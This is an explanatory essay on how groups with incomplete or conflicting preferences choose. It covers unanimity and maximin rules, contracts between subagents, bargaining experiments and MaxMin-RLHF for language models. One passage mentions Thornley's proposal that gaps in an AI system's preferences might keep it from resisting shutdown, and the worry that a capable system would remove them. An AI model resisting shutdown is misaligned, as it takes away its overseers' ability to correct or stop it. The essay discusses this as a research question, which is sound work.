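In their general proof, they look for a contract like this last one. Anchovy becomes more common as John waives more often, and less common as David does. If anchovy is more common than it was originally when both always waive, John can waive less often, and if it is less common, David can. Its frequency changes continuously, so some probability of waiving returns it to its original level. The contract then only replaces some mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer.

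The proof needs two options that the group ranks and a third that it can't rank against either. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. X, X⁺ and Y from the first section fit this pattern, since Alice and Bob rank X⁺ above X but can't rank Y against either. When no such trio is left, one utility function can represent the group's ranking of the options, with any remaining gaps treated as ties. So a group that takes every opportunity to gain from contracts ends up acting as if it had a single utility function.

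For David and John, this function is a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem. When both waive, the group ranks the toppings by their total scores, which are 8 for sausage, 5 for pepperoni, 4 for anchovy, 3 for mushroom and 0 for cheese. The randomised contract fits a sum that counts David's score twice. Pepperoni and anchovy then tie at 7, so the group can choose between them at random. Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. Here they result from a bargain, so they depend on which offers David and John expect and how they divide the gains.

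### What the contract needs

Each of them would like to break this contract. The table for equal chances is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each man expects more if he keeps his veto, whatever the other does. Even if they sign in good faith, one of them will regret it when the offer comes. If they hold mushroom, John loses 1 by accepting anchovy and gets nothing back, because this time David has nothing to give up. The contract therefore works only if somebody can enforce it, or if David and John are people who keep such promises.

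They also have to agree about which offers are likely. Suppose David thinks they will start with mushroom 10% of the time, and John thinks it is 50%. David then gains only if he waives less than 2/9 as often as John does, and John gains only if David waives more than half as often as John does, so no contract of this kind suits both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might still make a bargain possible, since people with different beliefs can often find a bet that both welcome. But that gain would depend on at least one of them being wrong, as in the case of the two politicians.

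The pizza example also requires David and John to think about future offers when they sign the contract, but afterwards to judge each swap only by the toppings involved. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this combination is odd, though they think it fits cases where a designer sets a system's preferences in advance. If David and John also look ahead while trading, they may accept a topping they like less because they expect to exchange it for a better one. The topping's value to them then changes as time runs out or as they learn more about the offers, so a contract that fixes one ranking of toppings would no longer be enough. They would have to agree on a policy for responding to new information.

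Commenters on *Why Not Subagents?* raise further obstacles. Contracts take time and money to write. One commenter cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a buyer and seller who each know only their own valuation can't always complete a trade that would benefit both. David and John could face a similar problem if each has to guess the other's scores. John would have a reason to exaggerate his dislike of anchovy so that David waives more often. Another commenter points out that many decisions are irreversible. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, David's waiver is worthless to John.

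Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that bargaining can break down. Their argument shows that David and John could gain from a contract, but not that they will reach one. Soares similarly concedes that today's markets often pass up certain gains. He also says that the bargain the parties choose depends on what they consider fair as well as on their utility functions.

### Planning ahead without a contract

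Wentworth and Soares argued about whether financial markets have a utility function. Wentworth returned to the argument more than a year later because of a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hopes that gaps in an AI system's preferences could keep it from resisting shutdown. If gaps always lead to missed gains, a capable system might remove them. Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the missed gains come from one way of choosing, which he calls the myopic veto rule. This rule rejects any swap that lowers some member's score, whatever the swap might lead to.

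He proposes another rule, the Caprice Rule, adapted from one by the philosopher Brian Weatherson for people with several probability functions. Under this rule, an agent compares whole sequences of swaps. It must not follow a sequence if another available one leads to a result that every utility function ranks at least as high and some function ranks higher. It can choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

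Suppose David and John have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy, and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Under the myopic veto rule, John blocks the first swap and they keep mushroom. Under the Caprice Rule, they can't keep mushroom, because both prefer pepperoni, which they can get. They make the first swap and may then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. Neither choice leaves them with an option that both like less than another they could have had, and the group still has no ranking of anchovy and pepperoni.

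Wentworth objected that an agent often doesn't know which offers will come. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will offer pepperoni after the swap to anchovy, and the group would accept it. Compared with keeping mushroom, the swap raises David's expected score from 1 to 2½ and leaves John's at 2, so the rule requires it. If the chance of pepperoni is below 50%, the swap lowers John's expected score, and the rule allows the group to keep mushroom.

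In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves more general results for a similar rule. He starts from Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015) proposes in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. This rule eliminates every option that the agent ranks strictly below another, and then any option that ties with an eliminated one. Petersen applies it to plans and also requires the agent to choose, among the plans that are acceptable now, one that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. He proves that, in decision trees of any size, an agent who looks ahead and follows the combined rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

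The memory matters when an agent gives something up. If the group can swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, neither swap goes against its ranking. But after both, it has mushroom when it could have kept pepperoni. Thornley's and Petersen's rules forbid the second swap after the first. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that the agent then has no reason to refuse, because pepperoni is no longer available and mushroom isn't worse than anything that is. He defends the principle that a choice should depend only on what still lies ahead.

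Gustafsson's objection doesn't seem decisive for a single agent with a gap in her preferences. She has no strict preference for mushroom over anchovy, so she can let her earlier plan settle the choice without giving up anything she prefers.

Wentworth raised another worry in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Once an agent has picked a plan, it may behave as though its preferences were complete from then on. Petersen replies that a plan doesn't reveal a preference. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. When it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule could just as well have gone to the water. Unforeseen options can sometimes force an agent's choice between two options that it can't rank. But Petersen proves that if the agent's options fall into separate classes that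 it can't compare, there will always be some options between which it can choose arbitrarily.

### When the members can bargain

These replies refute the claim that any agent with incomplete preferences must waste opportunities. They are less successful for David and John, because each of them has complete preferences and only the group's ranking is incomplete.

Suppose again that the group is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and gets only one offer. Planning ahead after they know their starting point doesn't help, because nothing follows the first swap. They have to compare plans before they know. Two principles then conflict, as Francis and Gustafsson explain in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Under one, the group may choose a plan if it is guaranteed not to lead to a worse outcome than the alternative. Keeping the vetoes satisfies this principle, because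 the group can't rank mushroom and anchovy, the options if they start with mushroom, or anchovy and pepperoni, the options if they start with anchovy.

According to the other principle, only the chances of each outcome matter. Keeping the vetoes gives equal chances of mushroom and anchovy, and waiving them gives equal chances of pepperoni and anchovy, so the group must prefer to waive them. Francis and Gustafsson defend this principle, and David and John have a simple reason to accept it here, since both expect to gain.

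Thornley's and Petersen's rules give the same result if the group applies them to whole plans at the start. But suppose the group then has mushroom, and its plan is to accept anchovy. A single agent with no preference between the two could follow the plan without regret. John, however, prefers mushroom, because anchovy lowers his score from 2 to 1, and he will veto the change if he still can. The group therefore needs him to give up his veto in advance, as he does under the contract.

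The rules also allow plans that a member would never accept. In the case with chances of 10% and 90%, no other plan is better for everyone than the one in which both always waive, so the group may choose it. David would then expect 2.1, less than the 2.8 he had with his veto. A single agent can choose arbitrarily among such plans because none of them is worse by her own ranking. But David has reason to care which one the group picks, and he will insist that his chance of waiving stays below 2/9.

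Petersen himself says that his results don't rely on subagents, and that collusion between subagents looks like a major hurdle to building an agent with incomplete preferences out of them. So Wentworth and Lorell's argument seems right for a group whose members can make binding agreements. But even such a group doesn't need to complete its ranking all at once, because it gains nothing by settling pairs of options it never expects to face.

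### Maximin without vetoes

A group that follows maximin doesn't need a contract to overcome David's objection to pepperoni. The lowest score is 4 for sausage, 2 for pepperoni, 1 for mushroom and for anchovy, and 0 for cheese. The group moves from anchovy to pepperoni because that raises the lowest score, and it never moves back. Swaps between mushroom and anchovy leave the lowest score unchanged, so the group is free to make them or not.

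But choosing the higher minimum at each decision doesn't give the highest minimum overall. Suppose the group keeps what it has when two toppings tie. In the case with equal chances, it ends up with mushroom half the time and pepperoni half the time, so David expects 1½ and John 2½. The lower figure, 1½, is no higher than it was with vetoes. If the group instead applies maximin once, to whole plans, it always swaps anchovy for pepperoni and swaps mushroom for anchovy two-thirds of the time, so David and John each expect 2⅙.

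This difference results from giving up independence, and it causes more trouble when the group has to carry out a plan that involves chance. Alice and Bob's best lottery under maximin gave Y with probability ⅔ and X otherwise, so that both expected 2⅓. Suppose the draw produces X. Alice now has 1 and Bob has 3, but the lowest score under Y would be 2, so the group wants to overrule the lottery it chose and switch to Y.

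The group also loses the advantage of the lottery by switching to Y. Petersen distinguishes three ways to deal with later choices. A naive agent picks the best plan at each moment without asking whether it will follow through, a sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them, and a resolute agent carries out its original plan even if it comes to prefer something else. The table shows what each approach gives Alice and Bob, assuming that each of them loses 0.3 when the naive group switches from X to Y.

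| Approach | What the group gets | Alice expects | Bob expects | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Y, after paying to switch if the draw gives X | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Sophisticated | Y for certain | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Resolute | The lottery | 2⅓ | 2⅓ | 2⅓ |

The naive group pays to switch from X to Y because the lowest score is 1.7 under Y, even after the fee, and only 1 under X. Yet both Alice and Bob would have done better if the group had chosen Y at the start. Maximin therefore violates the Pareto principle over the series, although it satisfies the principle in each decision. The sophisticated group foresees that it would abandon X, so the lottery would lead to Y anyway. It avoids the fee but can't get 2⅓. Only a group that can bind itself to keep X gets the lottery that maximin recommends.

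If the group can repeat the draw, it may never finish. Even when the draw gives Y, a new draw would raise the lowest expected score from 2 to 2⅓. Likewise, once the coin in Diamond's example has landed, one person has 0, so the group would rather flip again.

### May the group stick to the draw?

Diamond's example was meant to show that a fair chance has value in itself. If it does, the group doesn't have to treat the result of the flip as a new problem, because the loser had the same chance as the winner, and flipping again would take away what the winner fairly won.

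The economist Mark Machina defended this view with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but prefers to toss a coin. The son loses, then points out that she still prefers a coin toss to giving the treat to his sister. Machina thinks any mother would refuse to toss again, because the boy has had his chance. On his account, someone whose preferences violate independence shouldn't evaluate the remaining options as if the earlier risk had never existed.

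Gustafsson's principle rules out this defence too, because the loser's chance of winning is now in the past. But a group often has a reason to consider the past that a lone decision maker lacks. Alice agreed to the lottery because she might get Y, and Bob accepted the risk of Y because he might get X. If the group switches whenever the draw favours Bob, he took the risk of Y without any chance of getting X.

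The defence is weaker if the group adopted maximin out of concern for people who end up badly off. When the loser only misses a treat, it seems enough to tell them that the toss was fair. But if Alice's score of 1 means that she goes hungry, she is still hungry despite the chance she had yesterday. Such a group could take the minimum after the draw instead of before it, and rank lotteries by the expected value of the lowest score. The lottery over X and Y then gets ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2 = 1⅔, which is less than the 2 that Y gets, so the group chooses Y from the start and never wants to change its mind.

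This version satisfies independence but breaks the Pareto principle for lotteries. In Diamond's example, somebody always ends up with 0, so the coin flip scores 0. The group would rather give both people 0.4 for certain, although each of them prefers a 50% chance of 1. By Harsanyi's theorem, a group that doesn't use a weighted sum has to give up either the Pareto principle or one of the axioms of expected utility, such as independence.

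Under unanimity, the lottery causes no such reversal. If the draw gives X, Bob blocks a switch to Y, and he also blocks a second draw, which would lower his expected score from 3 to 2⅓. If the draw gives Y, Alice blocks a switch to X and a second draw. The group could therefore use maximin to choose the lottery and then give everyone a veto over changes to the result.

The same device would protect the pizza contract. If David and John treat their contract as the status quo, as Bewley treats an existing plan, John can't refuse anchovy on his own. Refusing would change the status quo, and David would block it because his score would fall from 3 to 1. When the contract calls for pepperoni, John can hold David to it in the same way. They still need someone to enforce these vetoes. If they used a random draw, they also need a record of the result.

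## How do the rules work when groups use them?

David and John agree on eight of their ten pairs of toppings, so the unanimity rule settles most of their choices. If they had ranked the toppings at random, they would have agreed on five pairs on average. The rule settles far fewer pairs in larger groups. If n members rank at random, each member after the first has an even chance of ranking a given pair the same way as the first, so the chance that all n agree is 2^(1−n). This gives the earlier figures of one half for two members and about 0.2% for ten.

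Members of real groups share some opinions, but larger groups are still less likely to be unanimous. Suppose each member has a 90% chance of taking the common view of a pair of options, independently of the others. Five members then all agree 59% of the time, and ten members 35% of the time. Even if the chance is 99%, a hundred members all agree only 37% of the time.

A group can sometimes choose without ranking every pair. David and John both like sausage best, so their disagreement about anchovy doesn't affect their choice as long as sausage is available. But members who rank options at random rarely share a favourite. With five options, two people have the same favourite 20% of the time and three people 4% of the time.

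### When almost nothing can be improved

Undecided members reduce agreement further. The economist Michael Mandler studies people whose preferences depend on the "frame", meaning the circumstances in which they choose, such as the date or what they already own. A common approach in economics applies the unanimity rule within each such person, so that a change counts as an improvement for her only if she would not oppose it in any frame.

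Suppose Alice and Bob have divided a stock of coffee and tea. Depending on the frame, Alice values a packet of coffee at anything from ½ to 2 packets of tea, and Bob at anything from ⅔ to 3. To be sure that selling coffee is worthwhile, Alice needs at least 2 packets of tea for each packet, but to be sure that buying it is worthwhile, Bob can give at most ⅔. If Bob sells instead, he needs at least 3, and Alice will give at most ½. No trade suits them both, so the division is Pareto optimal, meaning no other division is better for one of them without being worse for the other.

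If we move a little coffee from Alice to Bob, their ranges shift slightly but still overlap, so the new division is Pareto optimal too. People with complete preferences each have a single rate of exchange, and a small move usually makes the two rates differ, so both people could gain by trading. Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, shows that even a small variation across frames can make every division Pareto optimal. This would happen if Alice and Bob always valued a packet of coffee at between 0.9 and 1.1 packets of tea, however much of each they had. The Pareto principle would then give them no reason to prefer any division to the one they started with.

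*Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler, 2016) proposes adding up people's utilities separately for each group of goods. A planner has to compare how much Alice and Bob would each gain from extra coffee, and likewise for tea, but doesn't have to decide how much tea a packet of coffee is worth to either of them.

For example, suppose there are ten packets of tea and ten of coffee. Alice and Bob each get utility from tea equal to the square root of the number of packets they receive. Alice's utility from coffee is calculated the same way, and Bob's is twice as high as hers for the same number of packets. Total utility from tea is highest when they get five packets each, and total utility from coffee is highest when Alice gets two and Bob gets eight. This division is best whatever weight the planner gives coffee relative to tea, because it maximizes both totals.

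Mandler proves that exactly one division is best if the utility of each group of goods depends only on the goods in that group and each extra unit adds less than the one before. If having coffee changes how much people enjoy tea, there can be many best divisions, but their set is still much smaller than the set of Pareto optimal divisions can be. The planner's ranking remains incomplete, since the planner may be unable to rank a change that improves the division of coffee but worsens that of tea.

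Mandler's method gets its precision by removing vetoes. If Alice starts with five packets of each, she loses three packets of coffee and gets nothing in return. The method therefore suits a public authority that must divide things anyway better than it suits two people who can each walk away. Mandler accepts that comparing people's utilities is difficult, and argues only that incomplete preferences make it neither harder nor easier.

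### Exaggerating and holding out

So far everyone has reported their values honestly, but both rules can reward lying. Under maximin, Bob can get X by reporting that Y is worth 0.5 to him instead of 2. The lowest reported score for Y is then 0.5, while the lowest for X is 1. Alice can respond by reporting that X is worth 0.2 to her, and Y wins again. If there is no limit on the scores, whoever reports last wins.

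Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem. If Alice and Bob each give 0 to the other's favourite, then X, Y and Z all have a lowest score of 0, even though both like Z least. Leximin would at least reject Z.

Bob's lie would also change the result under the sum, since it cuts Y's total from 5 to 3.5, below X's total of 4. The two rules differ in larger groups. If a hundred people share Alice's scores, Bob has to report a score below −197 for Y to change the result under the sum, and on the 0–1 scale no score he can report is low enough. Under maximin, reporting 0.5 still changes the result.

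The unanimity rule doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so Bob gains nothing by exaggerating them. He can still lie about which option he prefers. Suppose Z is in force, and the group tosses a coin between X and Y if both members would accept either. Each member can then block the other's favourite by pretending that it is worse than Z.

| | Alice accepts either | Alice refuses X |
|---|---|---|
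| Bob accepts either | Coin toss (Alice 2, Bob 2½) | Y (Alice 3, Bob 2) |
| Bob refuses Y | X (Alice 1, Bob 3) | Z (Alice 0, Bob 1) |

Each of two members does best by refusing while the other gives way, but if both refuse, both get their worst result. When members can pay one another, anyone whose consent is necessary can also refuse in order to get a share of what the others stand to gain.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of voting rules on this problem in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Miller and Vanberg set out and test the theory in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*. In the theory, someone chooses a rule for a group without knowing which side she will be on in future decisions. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm from decisions that go against her, to zero under unanimity, but increases the time and effort of reaching agreement.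 She may therefore prefer a rule that requires less than full agreement, especially in a large group.

One objection to unanimity is that it blocks projects that help most people a lot and hurt a few people slightly. Miller and Vanberg reply that the winners can afford to compensate the losers, so some version of the project could get everybody's consent. But the losers can then ask for more than they would lose, which brings back the problem of holding out.

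### What vetoes do in the laboratory

A veto may not make people tougher, because someone might accept an offer under unanimity to avoid being the one person who blocks the deal. Miller and Vanberg had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three. One member proposed a division and the group voted on it. Each time a proposal failed, the money shrank by a tenth. Half the students decided by majority and half by unanimity, over fifteen periods with new groups each time.

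| | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| First-round proposals that passed | 87% | 70% |
| Rejections of offers at about 30% of the money | 48% | 64% |
| Rejections of offers below that level | 92% | 100% |

Part of the gap in the first row arises because a proposer needs two other votes under unanimity and only one under majority rule. The other rows show that individuals were also more demanding under unanimity, but only about low offers, since they accepted 90% of offers above 31% under either rule. Miller and Vanberg's explanation is that a person who rejects an offer under majority rule may be left out of the next one, which can't happen under unanimity.

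People who turned down an offer under unanimity gained little by doing so. In the 22 cases that Miller and Vanberg could follow, the average offer rose from 28% to 32% of the money available, but the money had shrunk by a tenth, so the new offer was worth about 29% of the original sum.

At these rates, failures in the first round would cost a group an average of about 60p of its £20 under unanimity and 26p under majority rule. But in the last ten periods, more than three quarters of proposals under majority rule gave one member nothing, while almost all proposals under unanimity gave everyone at least 30%. So a person who cares only about her average winnings has a slight reason to prefer majority rule, while a group that cares about its worst-off member has a strong reason to prefer unanimity.

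These students couldn't talk, threaten or plead, and only money was at stake. Discussion might make agreement easier, or give people more ways to hold out. The experiment also can't test maximin as a rule, because the equal shares came from each person protecting their own share, not from anyone ranking options by the lowest score.

In *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010), only one of three members had a veto. That member could block any proposal but couldn't pass one alone. According to Sung's dissertation abstract (2007), the money shrank by 50% after a failed proposal in some committees and by 5% in others. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than those without one. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the veto player, who was especially powerful when making the proposal. Sung suggests limiting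 veto players' right to propose, for example by not letting them chair the committee.

The result may also be relevant to groups that actually use a unanimity rule. Every member of such a group formally has a veto, but if only one is content with the status quo, the others have no reason to use theirs. That member is then in much the same position as Kagel, Sung and Winter's veto player.

A group may do better by waiting, however, if the amount to be divided can grow. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) draws on a model by Eraslan and Merlo in which this amount varies at random. Suppose three people can divide £15 now or wait for a sum worth £18 to them today, of which each expects a third. Under majority rule, the proposer can buy one vote for £6 and keep £9, so the group settles too early. Under unanimity, she would have to pay both of the others £6 and keep only £3, which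 is less than the £6 she expects from waiting, so she waits. In this model, unanimity always leads to efficient results, and majority rule sometimes doesn't. The experiments with shrinking sums could not show this advantage of unanimity, because waiting always reduced the amount to be divided.

### Do groups choose maximin?

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey tested this question with groups of students in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987). The students first learned four principles for choosing among distributions of income. To see what each principle meant in practice, they chose one, drew an income class from a bag, and found out what they would have earned under the others. They repeated this four times. Then each group discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously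 on one, before a random draw gave each member an income. If a group couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

The invented distributions below show how the principles differ.

| Distribution | Lowest income | Average income | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $6,000 | $25,000 | Highest average |
| Second | $11,000 | $23,000 | Highest average with a floor of $10,000 |
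| Third | $13,000 | $17,000 | Highest floor (Rawls) |

The fourth principle maximises the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) pools these results with later ones from Canada, the United States and Poland. Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The seven that failed were all in Poland, where the experimenters cut off discussion after five minutes and didn't let groups try again. Of the 81 groups that made a choice, about three quarters chose the highest average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average, and only one chose the highest floor, so nearly all the groups used the unanimity rule to reject the maximin rule. Later experiments, including some where people chose alone or by majority, have also mostly found little support for the highest floor.

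In the discussions, students worried about people starving, but also about whether anyone would work if the floor was too high. Groups that agreed to have a floor set it at different levels. The average was between about $10,000 and $11,000 at the three North American universities and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw.

The results count against maximin for incomes, at least among students playing for small sums. They are weaker evidence against Harsanyi, who wanted to maximise average utility rather than average income. If an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, an income floor can raise average utility even when it lowers average income. Rawls could reply that the draw decided one payment rather than a whole life, so the students had less reason to fear the worst position.

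The high rate of agreement doesn't show that unanimity would work as well for Alice and Bob, who aren't behind a veil.

### Training a language model for the worst-served group

Developers can apply maximin without getting people to agree. They often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people disagree, a single reward model mostly reflects the larger group.

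Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead train a reward model for each group and look for the language model that maximises

min over groups u of F(u) − β × D,

where F(u) is the average reward that group u's reward model gives the answers. D measures how far the new model has moved from the original one, and β sets the penalty for moving. They take the minimum from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, so that the model doesn't favour the majority.

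An example shows what the majority can lose under maximin. Suppose nine tenths of users want detailed answers and the rest want short ones, everyone scores the style they want at 1 and the other at 0, and the model can't tell who is asking. If we ignore the penalty, a model that maximises the average reward across users always gives detailed answers, which the majority scores at 1 and the minority at 0. Under maximin, the model gives each style half the time, so both groups get 0.5 and the average falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Maximin would give the same split whatever the sizes of the groups. But if a third style scored 0.9 with everyone, maximin would choose it, and the majority would lose only 0.1. The majority's loss therefore depends on how far the groups' wishes conflict and whether the model can find a compromise.

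*MPO* (2025) relates the method to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. Maximin amounts to using whichever weights make the sum lowest, as it did for Alice and Bob. In the example with two styles, each group gets a weight of one half, although one group is nine times as large as the other.

The groups' scores are also only estimates, and an error in the lowest one can change how the model answers everybody. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) identifies inaccurate estimates as a drawback of the original method. It keeps the maximin objective but learns traits that the groups share. For example, if two groups both want accurate answers and differ only about length, one group's comparisons can help estimate how much the other group values accuracy.

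Estimating each group's scores more accurately doesn't put them on a common scale. The usual reward model predicts choices from the difference between two answers' scores, so the zero of each group's scores is as arbitrary as Alice's was. If we add 1 to the minority's scores, its score is 1 for detailed answers and 2 for short ones. The majority is then never better off than the minority, so maximin always selects detailed answers.

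Developers could use the original model as the zero point and measure each group's gains from it, but a group that the original model served badly would then get no extra help.
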